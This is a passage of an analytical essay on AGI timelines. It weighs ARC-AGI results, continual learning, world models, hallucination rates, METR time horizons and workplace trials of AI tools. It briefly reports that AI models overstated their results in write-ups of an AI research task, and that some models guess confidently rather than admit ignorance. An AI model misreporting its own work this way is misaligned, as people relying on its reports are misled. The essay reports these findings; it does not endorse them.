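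Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure this ability. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows about three before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

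| Test | Human result | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Average of about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Average of about 60%; at least two people solved every puzzle | Under 5% (spring 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People can complete every game | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2%, or 100% with saved reasoning (December 2026) |

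The December 2026 figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was higher than the 24% reported a year earlier (ARC Prize, 2025). Competitors have to run their systems offline on modest hardware, so they trail the big companies, whose models had already reached 40% to 50% by then.

It took five years for an AI to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but less than six months for one to do well on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the leading models of spring 2026 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

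These percentages measure efficiency as well as completion. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took on each level. A system scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among people who finished that level. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than this baseline on average when it could keep its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

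Chollet now expects AGI sooner as a result, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which reports that he found progress twice as fast as he had expected. He had been much less impressed by the gains on ARC-AGI-2. In a Fast Company interview quoted in the online thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he called the companies' methods "preemptive brute forcing", meaning that they tried to guess every possible task in advance and train on it. Someone in the thread predicted that models would soon do well on ARC-AGI-3, and that Chollet would say the companies had gamed it and then release ARC-AGI-4. The high scores came, and ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but the commenter did not predict that Chollet would change his mind.

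There are two good reasons not to treat this gap as closed. First, ARC Prize itself points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Second, the improvement was narrow. Astra was far better at learning unfamiliar games, but Pixel Magazine notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its general index of knowledge, coding and reading, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol.

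Joscha Bach's complaint about systems that must first read the whole internet applies to Astra too, though people also come to a new game with years of experience. Some much smaller systems learn without internet data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. By December 2026, another small model trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are well below those of the large models, but they are hard to explain if neural networks can learn only from enormous amounts of data.

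### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the main obstacle to AGI to be AI's lack of continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from experience. A new employee is often not much use for the first few months, but she becomes valuable by learning how the firm works, which clients need careful handling and which of her own habits cause trouble. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally freeze them before release. Whatever the model works out while helping a customer is therefore lost when the session ends, unless something saves it as text.

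Patel still held this view in August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time and leaves written notes for the next beginner, who reads them and tries, followed by another. No set of notes will let the next student play well at the first attempt, no matter how many have tried before. Patel thinks the same will be true of much of what AI has to learn at work.

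Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also sees evidence in how AI companies spend their money. He observes that they pay a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be a waste if a system that learns like a person were close, because such a system could pick up Excel in its first week at work.

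Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever agreed with Patel that the problem was important, while people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. The newsletter Interconnects argued instead that bigger and better systems would give the same practical result without a special method for continual learning.

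ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence about this, because players have to remember what earlier moves revealed. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, built around OpenAI's tools, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and compressed it when it grew too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
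|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting with notes alone. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

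The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the sceptical reading of these results. This is a fair complaint about comparisons between companies, but a weak argument that the ability is missing. Both harnesses ran the same model. Keeping a player's earlier thoughts gives it no information about the rules of the game, and people also keep their thoughts from one move to the next.

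Harnesses can achieve even more when they impose a method. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% under the official set-up and 95.35% with the new harness, with no change to its weights. Where results were poor, Zeng and colleagues reran the games at a higher setting and kept the better score, which inflates the total somewhat but can't account for most of the gain.

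None of this is continual learning in Patel's sense. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the best competition entries, which scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. The entry's agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, but they never adjust their weights in response to the games they are playing.

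Such files can contain more than the saxophone story suggests, though. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A beginner who could leave behind a working program for playing the saxophone would save the next student a great deal of practice. Leaving programs behind will work for any skill that a program can capture, but it is much less promising for a skill such as judging whether a nervous client wants reassurance or the figures. A good test would be to put the same model in a job for six months and compare its work in the last week with its work in the first, because a score on a game that lasts a few hours can't show whether the model improves over months.

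### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In July 2026 the computer scientist Peter Denning raised a related objection about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but can't state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous in the 1960s, gave the example that we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd of thousands but can't say how. If a model learns mainly from text and experts can't put their skill into words, the text won't contain the skill.

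Polanyi's own example, face recognition, weakens this argument, because software now recognises faces very well and no programmer had to explain how. Neural networks are good at finding patterns that nobody can describe, provided that the patterns leave traces in the data. The difficulty is with knowledge that leaves few traces. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse may be responding to skin colour, breathing and posture, and hospitals record only some of these. Developers could collect more such data, but this would cost money and reduce privacy. No standard test of tacit knowledge exists, so this objection is difficult to confirm or refute.

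Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, makes a similar argument about hands. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors, which people rely on to do up a button or feel for a key. Companies that train humanoid robots on videos of people at work are leaving out touch. Brooks points out that speech and image recognition advanced once researchers had large datasets in a suitable form, and that nobody has a comparable dataset for touch. In January 2026 he predicted that robots in practical use would still be far less dexterous than people beyond 2036.

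Even if Brooks is right, clumsy robots would delay the full automation of labour much more than AGI, which requires only cognitive work.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that language models lack a world model. By this he means an internal picture of how things behave, which an animal uses to foresee what its actions will do. A child learns that unsupported objects fall long before she can talk. LeCun compares the amounts of data involved. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the total is

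16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, and most of it concerns things people never bother to write down. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company devoted to world models. The systems he favours learn from video by predicting a simplified description of what comes next rather than every pixel.

Some of the evidence from 2026 supports LeCun. ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts by the spring models and found a common failure that it called "True Local Effect, False World Model". A model would correctly identify the effect of one action but form a mistaken theory of the whole game. Chess provides similar evidence. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post from July, reports that language models play at barely the level of a novice, although their training text includes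 a huge number of games.

Astra is a strong counterexample to the broad claim that language models can't build world models. In its notes on ARC-AGI-3, it reduced each game to a shorthand for where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next. But this kind of shorthand suits a grid of coloured squares with fixed rules, not a physical setting like a kitchen. Visual perception also caused most of the errors in the test of easy questions described earlier. LeCun's objection is therefore weaker than before when applied to abstract worlds, but it still largely holds for physical ones. How much this delays AGI depends on how much cognitive work requires a feel for physical things, which an architect or a surgeon's adviser would need more than a tax lawyer.

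### Reliable reasoning and honest ignorance

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems resembling their training data and break down on others. His 2025 essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, extended this argument to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He was responding to an Apple study that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models' accuracy collapsed as the number of discs rose, and giving them the method for solving it did not help.

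Critics replied that the study partly measured how long an answer a model can produce. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and a model may run out of space before it can list them all. It could instead write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Marcus could fairly answer that this supports his long-standing recommendation to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as programs and logic. Case and Danger (2026) tried this on ARC-AGI-2 in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, which contains no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24%, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

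Small error rates matter in long tasks because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right with probability r, and nothing catches its mistakes, it completes n steps correctly with probability rⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% accuracy. Checking greatly improves the odds, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, where, unlike in much other work, a computer can verify the result.

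Marcus and others have often treated made-up facts as inherent to language models, since a model produces likely text whether or not it has learned the answer. Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

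| Model, autumn 2026 | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

If Astra and Argon each faced 1,000 questions and knew the answers to 600, then at these rates Astra would give about 236 false answers and Argon 16. Both are large language models, so a high rate of guessing can't be inherent to the technology. It seems to depend largely on what developers reward. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy. If a mistake instead loses k points, a guess raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. Researchers at OpenAI made essentially this argument in 2025, but the company's best model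 still guesses more often than not.

A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer questions it would have got right, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The rate also covers only facts, and a model that knows the limits of its knowledge may still reason badly or miscount objects. Even so, not knowing those limits is the weakness on the sceptics' list that developers most clearly know how to reduce.

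### How the 2025 arguments have aged

In 2025 several sceptics posted longer lists of these objections in online forums. One writer put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, which is surprisingly low even for a sceptic. The base-rate calculation described earlier gives about 0.65% for those seven years, even when it starts in 1956 with a yearly chance of only 1 in 1,000.

Many of the specific reasons sceptics gave look weak now. One was that OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. Another was that a language model would fail at a video game it had never seen, which is nearly what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Sceptics also said that AI had produced no new scientific insight, but it has since proved famous theorems. They predicted that AI agents would improve slowly because nobody had a collection of recorded tasks as large as the internet's supply of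 text. Agents improved quickly anyway, because they could practise in artificial environments and learn from the results.

Other sceptical arguments still hold. Nearly all the striking results of 2026 involve work that software can grade, which is the easiest kind for companies to train and test models on. The lists' requirements for AGI also include being as reliable as people are at their most reliable, and no current system is. Arguments based on jobs and productivity need evidence from real workplaces.

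The lists also included the ability to produce new ideas as well as a person can. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested a version of this for the research group Epoch AI. AI models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. This is a single task, and models advance quickly, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring inventiveness from mathematical proofs. A famous conjecture comes with a precise statement of what would count as success, whereas a researcher looking for a better way to train AI has to decide what to try and notice when an odd result is worth pursuing.

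One dispute in the forums was about how quickly a new approach could replace language models. The sceptical writer thought that language models would never become AGI and that any replacement would need more than seven years to go from an idea to a finished system. A commenter answered that language models themselves had been an obscure idea in 2018, and that seven years later they were doing well at almost every written exam. The sceptic replied that they were still not AGI. Both points are sound. An obscure method can become the dominant one in seven years, but this history doesn't show that the next method would reach human level in that time.

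### What the experts meant by "current approaches"

The forum lists also relied on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. One forum post said three-quarters of experts doubted that bigger language models would lead to AGI, but the survey question covered current AI approaches more broadly.

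In its narrowest sense, "current approaches" means training larger models on more text. The 76% may well be right to reject that plan, but the leading companies had already supplemented it with other methods, such as rewarding a model for solving problems by trial and error. In its broadest sense, the phrase covers everything built on neural networks, including models that write programs, search for solutions and keep files of what they have learned. Doubting all of that is a much stronger position, and the survey doesn't show how many respondents held it.

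The question also had no time frame. A respondent who believed that AGI needs one more major idea would belong to the 76%, but she could also believe that someone will probably have that idea by 2029 and expect AGI before 2031.

### Could learning human-like thought be impossible in practice?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data, because the computation would take an impossibly long time. In their proof, an imaginary engineer can have as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she wants and use any learning method. She only has to find a program of limited size that is slightly better than chance at responding as a person might.

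The difficulty comes from the number of possible situations. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The engineer can't store an answer for each, so she needs a compact rule that covers them all. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a method guaranteed to find such a rule quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. If they are right, no such method exists.

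The weak point of the proof is the word "guaranteed", which requires a method to work for every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns with no useful structure. Human behaviour is one particular pattern with a great deal of structure. In a 2024 reply, Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the patterns to be learned and ignores the built-in tendencies of real learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

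In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a neural network with three units is computationally hard in the worst case. Yet engineers now train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable weights, because the problems they care about are far from the worst case. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues also concerns reproducing human behaviour, and a system could do an accountant's work as well as an accountant without reproducing the accountant's mistakes or small talk. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that learning will succeed given enough data, but it gives no reason to expect failure by any particular date.

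### Which gaps need a new idea?

The most useful distinction for a forecast is between gaps that will shrink as companies do more of what they already do and gaps that need a new idea. Guessing is mainly in the first group, since some developers have already cut it to a few per cent. Lasting learning from experience seems most likely to need a new idea. Developers can save more notes and reasoning, but a model with frozen weights may never turn a year of practice into skill. Touch probably needs new sensors and a new kind of data, which is slow work even if it requires no great insight.

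Past scores are a poor guide to whether a gap will close with larger models or needs a new idea. On ARC-AGI-2, ever larger models stayed near zero, so anyone looking at the scores in early 2025 had good reason to think that scaling up would never work. Scores rose when the method changed and models began to reason at length and to write and test programs. Doing more of this then worked very well. A gap can therefore need a new idea for years and then close within months of someone finding it.

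The gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed partly in another way. Language models, saved files, and programs that test a theory against the evidence all existed before the test. In July 2026 Zeng and colleagues combined them and raised an existing model's score about sevenfold. In June it was correct to say that the model couldn't learn unfamiliar games, but that answer stopped being useful within weeks. The same could happen with continual learning if some mixture of larger memories, reusable programs and occasional retraining proves good enough for most jobs, even though none of them alone is what Patel has in mind.

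## Does success on tests carry over to ordinary work?

An AI can get top marks on a test and still be a poor replacement for a person, because test questions, unlike most paid work, are short, include all the necessary information and are marked against criteria set in advance. An employee asked for "something to show the board on Thursday" has to find out what the board already knows, notice that last quarter's figures are wrong and judge when the slides are good enough. Sceptics argue that test scores have risen much faster than AI's ability to do jobs, and that forecasts based on those scores therefore put AGI too early.

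Test designers choose questions that a computer can grade, because each new model makes a huge number of attempts and any other way of grading them would be expensive. These tasks are also the easiest to train on, so models get the most practice at the kinds of task that tests contain. Sarma and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data, and that leading tests often become too easy within two years of their release.

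### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, devised the time horizon to express test results in human terms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual version, which is set at a 50% success rate. The hours in a time horizon show how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

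METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It then runs the AI on each task six times, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. For a model with a horizon of h hours, the chance of completing a task of t hours is

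1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the value of β. In METR's 2025 data the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would perform like this:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
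| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. But the table shows how short a task has to be before such a model is dependable.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. But its chance of success varied widely from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned to tell these groups apart could choose tasks on which GPT-5 is much more reliable than average.

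### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

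A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the 27-hour horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach that length in autumn 2028, or in mid-2030 at the older rate of seven months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

On this reasoning, poor reliability would only delay AGI. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects stricter horizons to do the same. If β stays fixed, all the horizons double at the same rate. The 99% horizon would then reach 27 hours about 28 months after the 50% horizon did. But this assumes that the curve keeps its shape at the high success rates where METR has the least data.

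The horizons are quite uncertain. METR notes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The larger set that METR introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 then got a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

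Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. By March, one noisy result had made this forecast look much too conservative to her. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR obtained it on harder tasks.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Systematic errors as large as the differences between testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that might affect the doubling time more. METR may have given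 the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Another statistical problem is that a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which has all been at task lengths above 30 minutes.

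### What the measure leaves out

METR warns against treating a horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, it found similar growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could have a horizon of days in programming and minutes in some parts of an office job.

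The people METR times also know little about the project they are working on, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who knows a program well might fix in 20 minutes a fault that takes an outsider two hours, so a two-hour horizon may represent far less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks rarely involve other people, and a computer can score the result. In earlier experiments, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

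The November update included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have still improved at designing tests, where METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

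### Experienced programmers with and without AI

The best-known evidence of a gap between tests and work comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

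They expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. People who used AI every day were wrong about whether it saved them time, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time it saves.

METR found a likely reason when it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from projects like these to do alone. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for use. It lacked documentation, for instance, or proper tests for the new features. A maintainer would have had to finish the work, and checking someone else's nearly correct code can take longer than writing the code yourself.

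In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten programmers who had taken part before, AI reduced the time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 newcomers the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

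The 2025 slowdown was real, but it was measured with the tools of early 2025, and sceptics should stop citing it as a fact about AI in general. Within a year the best estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, and METR had to redesign the experiment because programmers had become so reluctant to work without AI.

### Freelance projects

AI companies have trained their models hardest on programming, so it may not be typical. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of work in *Remote Labor Index*, a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including architectural drawings, video animation, product design, games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent got the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decided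 whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality, over a third involved incomplete work, and some agents delivered files that wouldn't open.

The projects' length alone can't explain scores this low. With a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and the same β as before, METR's curve would give GPT-5 about a 20% chance of success on an 11.5-hour task, around 12 times its actual score. The rest of the gap must come from the kind of work and how it was judged. Many projects required visual judgement, and vision is a persistent weakness of language models. The models also had to meet a high standard, set by a freelancer who had done the job professionally.

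In early 2026 the best published score on this index of freelance work was still below 5%. That figure describes only the previous winter's models, and much stronger ones have come out since. But scores stayed low during months in which METR's time horizons more than doubled. The index also leaves out much of ordinary employment, because it excludes projects that require teamwork or talking to the client.

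### Work inside the AI companies

OpenAI has published more recent figures about its own research staff. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning an AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

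A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), made the intern look less dependable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running trained models. The two reports are consistent, because a system can complete some tasks that take days while failing at many that take hours.

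A 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the best result on METR's tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

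These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam reconstructed the test horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's direct measurements. OpenAI's employees also know their projects well, so a task that takes one of them 12 minutes might take METR's testers an hour. And some of the tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone. But these factors wouldn't fully explain a 33-fold difference.

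How much the gap delays AGI depends on whether it is growing. If horizons in real work stay at a thirty-third of those on tests, they are only about 18 months behind. That would barely affect a forecast for 2031. If they double more slowly than those on tests, the delay gets longer every year. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from tests predicted. This is only four months of data from one company, but it is the strongest evidence here for the sceptics, because it concerns the rate of progress in real work.

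Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If METR's trend continues, a model could complete an 80-hour test task half the time by about May 2027. Sceptics could reasonably wait to see whether models do as well on projects that employers need.

### AI as a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which individuals start using the products and organisations then change how they work. Each happens at its own speed, and rapid progress in methods need not bring rapid product development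 or adoption.

Their argument about reliability is strongest where mistakes do serious harm. They give the example of software that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's evaluation, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. A hospital with this experience will sensibly test the next product for a long time before relying on it.

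*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and others, tested 14 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. This is compatible with METR's finding that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, because METR's figure is an average over many tasks. The paper instead examined whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in wording, and whether it can identify when it is likely to be wrong. An employer needs to know all of this before leaving a system unsupervised.

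Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, responding to METR's November update, welcomed the more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### Electric motors and chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

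In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor, which saved some fuel. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant replacing factories that still worked, and engineers and managers had to learn how to design the new ones. Productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

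The obvious reply is that software spreads much faster because nobody has to rebuild a factory to use it. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and Udinmwen reports that some run up bills as high as $23,000 a day. These researchers adopt AI unusually quickly because they build it and can check the code it writes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That survey is more than two years old and predates useful agents, so today's share is probably much higher.

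The comparison with the electric motor is also weaker for AGI than for today's AI. The motor was a new kind of machine, and factories had to change to suit it. If a business has to reorganise its work around an AI's weaknesses, the AI is not yet AGI. A system that matched a capable person could join a video call, read the company's files, ask colleagues questions and learn the job, and firms already know how to take on someone like that.

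### Does slow adoption mean that AGI is far off?

Power stations were working in 1882, long before they brought productivity gains. AGI could likewise exist for years before it had much effect on the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the date of AGI matters much. In another 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no threshold of ability would bring sudden economic effects. Someone could accept their argument and still expect AGI by 2031.

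Slow adoption could delay AGI itself. Some skills are rarely written down, and developers may be able to teach them only by putting AI into real workplaces and learning from its mistakes. Self-driving cars improved slowly partly because companies couldn't safely let them gather experience on every road. If much office work also has to be learned through practice, cautious employers will slow the research. Slow sales would also leave AI companies with less money for compute.

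Companies may be slow to adopt AI because of regulation or habit, which have nothing to do with what it can do. But if a bank tries an AI and its staff have to redo the work, that is direct evidence that the system can't yet match them. The freelance projects and OpenAI's internal tasks provide this direct evidence, since people gave the work to AI and it often failed. A forecast of when AGI will exist should give these results much more weight than national productivity figures.

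## Will AI progress slow down or speed up?

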